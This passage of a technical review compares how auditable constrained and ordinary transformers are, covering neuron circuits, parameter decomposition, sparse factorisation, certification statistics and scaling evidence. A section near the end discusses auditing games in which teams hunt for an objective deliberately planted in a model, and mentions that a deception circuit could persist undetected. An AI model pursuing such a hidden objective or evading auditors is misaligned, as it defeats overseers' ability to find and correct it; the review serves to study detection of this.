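In 4–8% of heads in six models with up to 235 billion parameters, applying this matrix twice gives almost the same result as applying it once and multiplying by a number α. For matrices of full rank, this holds exactly when V O_j = α_j I. Any other head i in the group then satisfies

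T_i T_j = O_i (V O_j) V = α_j O_i V = α_j T_i

In a simple case, V reads only the first entry of a vector. Head 1 multiplies that entry by (2, 1), and head 2 multiplies it by (3, −1). For the input (5, 7), head 1 alone writes (10, 5). If head 2 acts first, it writes (15, −5). Head 1 then turns this into (30, 15), which is three times what it writes alone, and the factor of 3 comes entirely from head 2.

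This always works when there is only one value channel. Real heads have many, so V O_j is a matrix that needn't resemble a multiple of the identity. Feng and Li therefore tested the relation on 1,458 pairs of heads from seven models. The factor measured from head j alone accounted for a median of 91–94% of the combined matrix, depending on the model. When they paired heads from neighbouring groups instead, only 1–5% of the expected factor remained.

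The architecture guarantees the shared value matrix, but the relation also requires V O_j to be close to a multiple of the identity. Training tends to produce this property but does not guarantee it, and only a small share of heads have it. The heads in a group also remain distinct. Among pairs in which both heads had the property, the median squared cosine similarity between their matrices was 0.32 to 0.49, where 1 would mean that they were identical apart from scale. An auditor who traces a behaviour to one key-value set may therefore still have several different operations to explain.

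Feng and Li call their conclusions "structural" and caution that they haven't shown that a model's predictions depend on the relation. The caution is warranted because heads in the same group belong to the same layer and read the residual stream at the same time, so none receives another's output from that layer. The equation describes what would happen if one head's matrix acted after another's, which the model doesn't do. To find out whether the regularity matters, researchers would have to disrupt it in a working model, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the predictions change.

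## What can be read from ordinary transformers without changing them

Grouped-query attention saves developers money, but most constraints meant to help auditors lower accuracy, require more computing power, or both. These constraints are worthwhile only if an auditor learns more from the constrained model than current tools can extract from an ordinary one. Those tools improved in 2026, and some of the new results weaken the usual reason for redesigning transformers, that the parts of a dense model are too tangled to trace.

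### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers often trace circuits through the features of sparse autoencoders or transcoders because they expect circuits of raw neurons to be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this belief came partly from measuring the wrong vector. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons, just before the MLP's last matrix mixes them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller.

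Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They ranked neurons with a method called RelP:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Treat the model as linear around this input by holding fixed the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the gating factor in each activation function.
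3. Calculate how strongly each neuron affects the difference between the two verbs' logits in this linear version.
4. Multiply that by the change in the neuron's activation when the subject switches between singular and plural.

If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 when the subject changes, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit difference, the neuron scores 0.8. RelP needs one backward pass. Integrated gradients, the older method, needed ten in this experiment and ranked the neurons less well.

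They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, fixed the others at their averages and ran the original model on sentences they had held back. If m is the logit difference, their measure of faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(no neurons)] / [m(full model) − m(no neurons)]

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. In the reverse test, which fixes the circuit's neurons and leaves the others free, the ideal score is 0. About 200 neurons came close to ideal on both tests, so the remaining neurons could not do the task on their own. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller at the same quality, and they add reconstruction error.

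A behaviour can depend on few neurons even in a dense model, which weakens the case for redesign. But each of those neurons may also have other functions, and the connections between them are still dense. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, while the string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model has nine edges. The tasks and models are too different for a precise comparison, but weight sparsity can clearly still help by reducing the number of connections.

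The neuron circuits also leave attention unexplained. The ablations hold only MLP neurons at set values, so every attention head keeps running, and RelP treats the attention weights as fixed. An auditor learns which neurons matter for the verb, but not why a head reads from "athlete" instead of "managers".

In a second experiment, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and sorted the 23 with meaningful labels into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

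These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have functions people can name. But the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose the scaling factor for each group. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition divides a trained model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed, each weight matrix becomes a sum:

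W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the matrix reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the part reads only the 3 from the input (3, 5) and outputs 3u, which is (0, 6). A matrix can have more parts than dimensions, which allows for superposition.

Training also produces a network that predicts which parts the model needs at each token. The other parts must be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random combinations and ones an adversary chooses to do the most damage. The commenter on Drori's post proposed the same safeguard for pruned circuits.

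They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use across its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
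|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts switched on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each part scaled by its predicted importance | 2.99 | 9% |

With all parts on, the decomposition is nearly exact. But the version that relies on the parts marked as needed predicts text only as well as the original did after 9% of its training. The short list of 205 parts therefore misses much of what the model learned later, quite possibly including rare or subtle behaviours.

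The method works best on attention, where it can explain why a head reads from a particular token. The attention score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. A pair contributes to the score if the current token activates the query part, the earlier token activates the key part, and the two parts match in that head. In the second layer, 15 query parts and 48 key parts make 720 possible pairs.

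One pair of query and key parts is active at almost every token and directs attention to recent tokens. Removing its query part sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Another pair joins a query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key part for "it", so the model can recognise phrases like "it is". This pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

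Most of these parts span several heads. This is a problem for any audit that counts heads, because one operation can look like a circuit of five heads, and one head can take part in several operations. Structural constraints on individual heads may therefore constrain the wrong unit. But Bushnaq and colleagues haven't worked out how the pairs combine across attention layers, and they say they have barely begun to analyze attention, even in this small model.

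### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the parts that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned once with an adversary and once without.

| Pruning | Parts kept | Probability of "her" | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

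The six-part circuit seems simple to explain. Four parts carry to the next position the information that a princess is female, and two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". It looks excellent by the usual test because it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does.

The set of parts found without an adversary fails under attack because it leaves out the parts that normally hold back competing predictions. An adversary can make "her" almost impossible by switching some of the discarded parts back on, fully or partly. A similar test on closing an angle bracket gave 14 parts without an adversary and 158 with one.

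Small circuits from ordinary models therefore deserve the same suspicion as Drori's pruned ones. So do Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, although those were chosen by ranking rather than by search. It would be useful to run the same attack on weight-sparse models. If their circuits stayed at about a dozen nodes, while dense circuits for the same task needed 150 parts, that would be strong evidence for building in sparsity.

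Even the 150-part circuit isn't a full explanation. Its connections come from gradients, which reduce each nonlinear interaction to a single number that may hold only for that prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand the whole graph.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model without training examples. By changing what one part writes, they made the model complete emoticons with surprised faces. A small conventional add-on, fine-tuned on 947 examples, achieved this with fewer side effects. When they trained the add-on on only ten examples, it did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse across the whole dataset.

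### Making the weights sparse after training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get the benefit of sparse weights without training a sparse model. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB, in which many entries of A and B are zero. This creates intermediate units between A and B, each of which reads some input channels through its column of A and writes to some output channels through its row of B. An auditor can therefore rank and ablate these units as they would neurons.

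They first replaced one MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, a few thousand tokens were enough to fit the factors, while transcoders needed about a million to reach a similar loss. At matched loss, the new circuits had fewer edges than those from transcoders or from a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The original version didn't predict text well enough to include in this comparison.

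The factors have fewer edges than the original matrix, but still many. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 input and 768 output channels, and its factors together have half as many nonzero entries. If it has about 768 units, like other matrices of this size in the paper, each unit has about 1,500 edges on average. In the weight-sparse model, the four neurons and attention channels that close a string have 41 edges in total.

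Yan and colleagues also compared their factors with exact factorisations, which needed more edges. They conclude that the benefit comes from sparsity, not from factorising the matrix. But a unit in an exact factorisation typically connects to all 3,840 channels, so much of the difference comes from how they count edges.

Replacing one matrix leaves most of the model unchanged, but when all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small were replaced, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. The nonzero entries were then fine-tuned.

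| Model | Training data | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The comparison model is only about 68% sparse, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models are about 99.9% sparse, so this is limited evidence that sparse factors can replace sparse training with less compute. The two approaches gave similar circuits on two of four tasks. On the other two, indirect objects and docstrings, removing the circuit barely hurt the model trained sparse from the start. That model may never have learned those tasks well, or the ranking may have put the wrong units in the circuit.

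As with attention-sparse models, the fine-tuned version with a loss of 3.44 may no longer work the way the original GPT-2 does.

Yan and colleagues give one detailed example for attention. When they removed a single query unit from a head in GPT-2, most of the head's attention shifted to the first token, which often receives attention when nothing matches. The unit evidently helps the head find something, but a result from one prompt doesn't establish what that is in general. Yan and colleagues also warn that a different starting point or different data could produce different units, and that their circuits aren't guaranteed to cover rare cases that matter for safety.

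### What a finite experiment can certify

An auditor who has found a circuit must still decide how many experiments are enough to trust it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. It defines a certificate as a rule that accepts a false claim with probability at most α, usually 0.05, whatever the model's true mechanism.

Their central quantity, D*, measures how much information each experiment gives, on average, for telling the true mechanism apart from the closest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to accept the claim needs on average at least

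log(1/α) / D*

experiments. Suppose an auditor claims that a set of heads carries the model's answer in more than 90% of cases. If the true figure is 95%, the minimum is about 180 experiments. If it is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. A claim that is only just true is therefore expensive to certify, and their own certificates cost 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

They tested such claims on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they recorded each claim and its expected cost. In each experiment, they patched the last-token outputs of some attention heads from one prompt into another with a different answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

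Of 223 claims that a given number of heads is enough, 220 were certified, using between 32 and 45,000 experiments each. The 5% limit on the chance of certifying a false claim applies to each claim separately, so if all 223 were false, about 11 could have passed. But every certified set of heads also met its target on fresh prompts. The more common practice of measuring success on a fixed batch of prompts is much less reliable. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

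Accuracy is also a poor guide to mechanism. Three Qwen2.5 models each recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the answer depended on exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both the smaller and the larger model.

A certificate covers only the stated claim. By this test, three heads are enough for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The two results don't conflict, because the test swaps heads only at the last token and leaves the rest of the model running. It identifies the heads that output the answer, but not the earlier heads that compute it.

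### Do the same limits apply to constrained models?

The statistical argument also applies to models designed for auditors, though the seven models were not. An auditor measuring whether four neurons in a weight-sparse model carry an answer faces the same error rates and needs the same minimum amount of measurement. Sparse models trained from different random starts can also reach the same answers by different mechanisms, so an auditor can't tell from a model's behaviour alone which mechanism it uses.

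Properties that the architecture guarantees, such as a permanently masked edge, need no experiments, so the limits don't apply equally to them. In He and colleagues' terms, a known constraint rules out some of the mechanisms that could make a claim false. The closest remaining mechanism is at least as far away as before, so certifying the claim never requires more experiments and may require fewer.

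Constraints could reduce an auditor's work most when the claim is that no smaller circuit is enough, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller candidate. In the ordinary models, testing all single heads took about 1,000 experiments, and testing all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. A design that guarantees most heads can't carry the relevant information would leave fewer candidates to test, but sparse attention that depends on the prompt wouldn't.

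### Searching for a planted objective

All of these methods start with a known behaviour, such as choosing a pronoun or naming a capital, but an auditor of a deployed model may not know what to look for. Auditing games test this harder task by having teams look for a planted objective without being told what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example.

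Such a game could compare constrained models with ordinary dense ones more fairly than circuit sizes do. Researchers would plant the same objective in one model of each kind, with equal loss, then give the teams the same time and tools. If teams found the objective more often in the constrained model, the structure would have helped them audit it, which edge counts can't show.

Weight-sparse models are probably too limited to pursue a hidden objective. A model like OLMo-7B, which Draye and colleagues gave sparse attention after training, is a better candidate. Researchers could plant the objective before making the attention sparse, and so also learn whether the extra training removes the objective that auditors are supposed to find.

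## Whether the gains survive in larger models

Most of the constrained language models described so far are small. SoLU and the attention-sparse OLMo-7B are exceptions, but developers deploy models far larger and more capable than OLMo-7B.

A constraint on attention could fail in larger models in three ways. The model could need too much compute for what it can do. Its explanations could grow too long to use. Or training could move more computation out of the constrained part, so that the explanations stay short but cover less of the model.

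### A readable GPT-3

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as comparable dense ones, and their designers hope to reach the level of GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a readable, weight-sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. Going by published estimates, that is at least one and a half times as many as GPT-4 took (about 2 × 10²⁵) and perhaps more than half as many as xAI's Grok 4 took (about 5 × 10²⁶).

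A large developer could afford that once, as a research project. Training a readable GPT-4 would take 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 4 to 40 times the estimate for Grok 4.

These sums assume that the multiple stays the same as models grow, but Gao and colleagues measured it on small models. Whether it holds depends on how quickly each design improves with more computing power. In many experiments, the loss follows a power law,

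L = F / C^γ

where C is the number of training operations, and F and γ are constants for each design. Suppose γ is 0.050 for dense models and 0.045 for sparse ones, and that a small sparse model needs 100 times the compute of a dense one. To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model's compute has to grow as the dense model's compute raised to the power 0.050/0.045, or 1.11. Each tenfold increase in the dense budget then raises the multiple by about 1.3, and after five such increases it is about 360. If γ were 0.055 for sparse models instead, the multiple would fall to about 35. These exponents are invented, but they show how a difference too small to notice at one size can decide whether a design is affordable at another.

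### Rankings that change with size

Real architectures differ in this way. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. They then fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tests. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, one set of these tests.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
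|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 56.1 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 73.4 | – |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |
| ALBERT | – | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search over designs, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three, so testing only small models would have led to the wrong choice. Performer replaces softmax attention with an approximation that needs less compute on long texts. Going from Base to Large lowered its pretraining loss by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. Across sizes, the ordinary transformer gained the most from extra compute, although it wasn't always the best at a given size.

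The Universal Transformer and ALBERT are the most relevant to auditing because both reuse one set of weights in every layer, which would give an auditor fewer weights to study. But this sharing made the models hard to scale. The large ALBERT has only 34 million parameters, compared with 738 million in the large ordinary transformer, yet it does nearly as much computation.

ALBERT's results also cast doubt on the common practice of comparing models by pretraining loss. As ALBERT grew, its pretraining loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1, and its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 77.1 to 27.3. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore perform very differently after fine-tuning. Studies of weight-sparse and attention-sparse models rely on matching this loss, so they could miss declines in ability that appear only on particular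 tasks.

Tay and colleagues scaled most designs by conventions that engineers had developed for the ordinary transformer, which may have given that design an advantage. They also shared ALBERT's weights between the part that reads the input and the part that writes the output, which is more sharing than usual, and suggest that this may partly explain its decline. None of the ten designs was meant to help auditors, so we can't use the experiment to predict how sparse weights would scale. But it does show that results at one size aren't enough to establish whether a design's gains will survive in larger models.

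### Does a known symmetry keep paying?

Symmetry is the constraint with the best evidence on scale. The first tests of GATr, the equivariant transformer for three-dimensional data, left open whether its advantage would last with more computing power. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained GATr and an ordinary transformer to predict how colliding rigid objects move, using from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. GATr's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's across this range. Their fitted power laws were

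ordinary transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

GATr: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

Taken literally, these equations imply that GATr's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and disappears at around 10²⁷ operations. But the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the advantage could just as well be constant or growing. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested, and Grok 4 is estimated to have used about 50 million times as much compute as their largest run.

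The comparison between GATr and an ordinary transformer measured compute in theoretical operations, not hours of training. GATr's software used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The ordinary transformer could also match GATr when data was scarce, if it trained for thousands of passes on examples that had been randomly moved and rotated. That would be enough if only accuracy mattered, but a model trained this way respects the symmetry only approximately, so an auditor has no proof that the symmetry holds for every input.

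Even the ordinary transformer in this comparison had some structure built in. Half its attention heads could attend only within a single object, and its output layer forced each object to move rigidly. Brehmer and colleagues added these restrictions to both models because they improved performance.

In a later experiment, the benefit grew with scale. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The last column, calculated from the paper's scaling exponents, shows the fraction of the loss that remains after a tenfold increase in compute.

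| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent γ | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, including angles among four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More complex objects that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

Most of the improvement in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results seems to come from richer geometric features, not from the symmetry alone. The bottom three networks all build in the symmetry, yet they differ from each other far more than EGNN differs from the unconstrained network. Within eSEN, allowing more complex features also improved the exponent. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that designers shouldn't leave a model to discover symmetry for itself, especially at scale. Richer features may make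 a network more accurate without making it easier to interpret.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to impose the symmetry through the training objective, by penalising the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of each molecule. This took six times as much compute per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. Building a symmetry into the architecture can therefore scale differently from encouraging it with a penalty, though they tested only one simple penalty.

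Their networks pass messages between atoms and aren't transformers, which they had found unstable when scaled up for this task. But in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary transformers with up to 1 billion parameters to predict molecular energies and forces. On some measures, the largest was about as accurate as a network with built-in physics trained with the same data and compute. This is consistent with the different exponents, because two designs that improve at different rates can be equally accurate at one budget.

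The unconstrained transformer also developed recognisable structure. In early layers, attention between two atoms was roughly proportional to the inverse square of their distance, like an electrostatic force. In later layers it was roughly proportional to the inverse of distance, like electrostatic energy. Most of the attention in early layers also fell within about the same range that engineers choose by hand for physics-based networks. Kreiman and colleagues then trained transformers on simulated energies that depended on distance according to a rule they had set. The attention weights came closer to that rule as the models and datasets grew.

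Scale therefore made this ordinary model's attention easier to relate to the physics. But the pattern is an average over many atoms, and some heads instead attended to an atom's nearest neighbours however far away they were, or attended more to distant atoms than to close ones.

Results on molecules probably give too optimistic a picture of sparse language models. Building a correct symmetry into a model mostly rules out wrong answers, because the laws of physics don't depend on which way a molecule faces. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a model needs only one weight in 1,000 to continue a sentence correctly. Sparsity removes useful functions along with useless ones, so it may make a larger model worse at each new task it learns.

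### Whether the explanations stay usable

Lieberum and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) tested whether interpretability methods developed on small models work on Chinchilla, DeepMind's dense 70-billion-parameter model. They studied how Chinchilla produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard tools still worked, and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that directly produce the answer.

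Locating the important components carried over to a large model much better than explaining what they represent. On multiple-choice questions, some heads attend to the letter of the correct answer. Lieberum and colleagues could greatly compress these heads' queries, keys and values on ordinary questions without hurting performance, and what remained seemed to encode an answer's place in the list. When random labels replaced A, B, C and D, that interpretation only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

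Making a model sparse doesn't guarantee a short explanation. After losing more than 99% of its attention edges, OLMo-7B still has about 590,000 open on a 512-token text. Venkatesh claims that architecture matters more than size, which would be encouraging if true, but the evidence comes from two model families that differ in many other ways.

Ordinary models also take more resources to study as they grow. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods scale poorly, and that training transcoders that span all the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. Sparse training still takes far more compute. If a GPU performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 5,000 GPU-hours come to about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Even the lower estimate for a weight-sparse GPT-3 is over 5,000 times that. The ratio is rough because the models differ in size, but a developer with a fixed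 compute budget could run many studies of dense models with the compute needed to train one sparse model.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which many recent language models use, add another difficulty. They replace an MLP with many smaller ones, from 8 to 256 or more, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation can change which experts the later layers choose. An auditor then can't easily separate the effect of the patch from that of the new experts. The weight-sparse and attention-sparse models have no such routers, so their results don't address this problem.

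Longer explanations might matter less if language models could read them for us. Barez and colleagues describe automated agents that choose their own tools, form hypotheses and test them on another model. So far, giving such agents current tools for inspecting internals has not clearly made them better than agents that only observe behaviour. This comparison would be worth repeating on a constrained model. If its internals are easier to follow, access to them should help an agent more than access to a dense model's internals does.

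### Displacement in larger models

Two earlier results are consistent with displacement growing in larger models, though both could have other causes. SoLU's advantage in readable neurons mostly disappeared in its 64-layer model, and CRATE's lead over GPT-2 narrowed at 12 layers.

The gains could shrink in larger models, because a larger model learns more features and so benefits more from packing them into whatever part the designers left unconstrained. But a larger model also has more room, which reduces the need to pack them, and widening the weight-sparse models did make their circuits smaller. Barez and colleagues take SoLU's failure as a sign that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight sparsity does.

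Researchers could test this for a particular design by repeating the transcoder comparison suggested for the attention-sparse GPT-2 at three or more sizes, with the constrained and dense models matched on loss at each size. They would compare how many active features each model needs for the same reconstruction error. If the constrained model needed 1.1 times as many as the dense one at the smallest size, 1.5 times as many at the next and 2.2 times as many at the largest, that would be good evidence that displacement grows with scale. A steady ratio would suggest that it doesn't.

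### Named concepts and what leaks through them

Displacement can also happen inside the constrained part. Guide Labs, an AI company, built Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its predictions through named concepts. The appeal for an auditor is that the labels come with the model instead of from examples collected afterwards. But a concept's score may carry information beyond what its name describes.

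Suppose a model gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for "formal tone". It could give formal texts 0.91 when the next word should be singular and 0.92 when it should be plural. If a later layer multiplies the score by 500, that difference of 0.01 becomes 5 logits, which multiplies the odds of the plural over the singular by about 150. An auditor would see a high score for formal tone in both cases, and the label would be accurate, but the score would also be controlling grammar.

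Mahinpei and colleagues found this kind of leakage in models that predict human-labelled concepts as an intermediate step, and reported that natural remedies didn't fully remove it (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would close the channel in the example above, but ten concepts that are irrelevant to a text could still carry information through 1,024 on-off patterns. A longer list of concepts allows more of a model's computation to be described in words, but it also leaves more room for information that the words don't cover.

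Those findings are a reason to test whether Steerling-8B leaks, though they don't establish that it does. Scores on ordinary benchmarks can't show this, because leaked information would improve them. A more useful test would be to round the concept scores, or replace them with scores from human raters, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Auditors could also change one concept on new texts and check whether the change affects words unrelated to the concept's name. They would need to examine any path that bypasses the named concepts as closely as they would the MLPs in an attention-sparse model.

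### How two surveys judge the trade-off

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, scores 21 designs from 1 to 10 on efficiency, expressiveness (how well they can represent relations between tokens) and interpretability. No design has the top score on all three. A selection shows the pattern:

| Design | Efficiency | Expressiveness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 4 | 10 | 6 |
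| Grouped-query attention | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| DashAttention | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Longformer | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Mamba | 10 | 7 | 5 |

DashAttention, a 2026 design, uses entmax to choose which tokens to read. Its designers report that its core computation runs up to 3.3 times as fast as a highly optimised version of ordinary attention, though nobody has reproduced this independently. If the result holds up, exact zeros in attention would be worth adopting for efficiency alone, as grouped-query attention is, and the usual objection about computational overhead would no longer apply.

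The interpretability scores are much weaker evidence. One person assigned all of them, and Singh acknowledges that they mostly reflect which tools exist for each design, not how readable it is. When Singh randomly moved every score by up to one point, a method's overall rank changed by more than one place in about two thirds of trials, on average, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 means very little. Each design also gets a single score for all sizes, so the survey can't show whether any advantage holds in larger models.

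Barez and colleagues list unstable training and scalability as the main weaknesses of weight-sparse training. They have a similar reservation about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. People can plot these curves and sometimes recover a formula from them, but the networks take more compute to train than ordinary MLPs, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

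Many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Barez and colleagues also consider this largely untested, and recommend combining interpretability methods with behavioural tests and other safeguards. A developer might accept a slightly weaker model if a constraint helped auditors catch dangerous flaws they would otherwise have missed, but shorter circuits alone are a poor reason to spend 100 times as much.

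### Uses for models that stay small

A constrained model can be useful without matching the largest systems. Researchers can study it to learn what mechanisms are possible, then look for them in other models. The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model helped researchers find a mistake that dense models also make, and that sparse model was far smaller than GPT-4.

Studying a more readable substitute for a model works better for finding a flaw than for ruling one out. Barez and colleagues warn that the original may still have a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the substitute. Small models can also be harder to understand than they look. Three teams studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first proposed an explanation of how the networks work, the second argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and the third found both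 incomplete.

On narrow tasks, such as finding names in news reports or flagging abnormal laboratory results, the readable model can do the job itself, so the problem of transfer doesn't arise. The Transformer Program for finding names beat a small ordinary transformer. The extra compute can also be affordable at this size. If a dense model costs $20 to train, a constrained one that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute costs $2,000 to $20,000, which may be acceptable for a medical or financial decision. It would also cost more to run, so it would suit decisions that are few and important.

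For molecules and other problems with an exact symmetry, designers may not have to give up any accuracy. The equivariant networks were more accurate than unconstrained ones at most of the budgets tested, and their guarantee holds at any model size because it doesn't depend on the weights.

The narrow model has to receive input that the auditor can also check. If a large dense model first summarises a patient's records and a small readable model then makes the decision from the summary, the auditor can follow the decision but not how the large model selected what to leave out. The hard-to-read computation would then happen outside the audited model.
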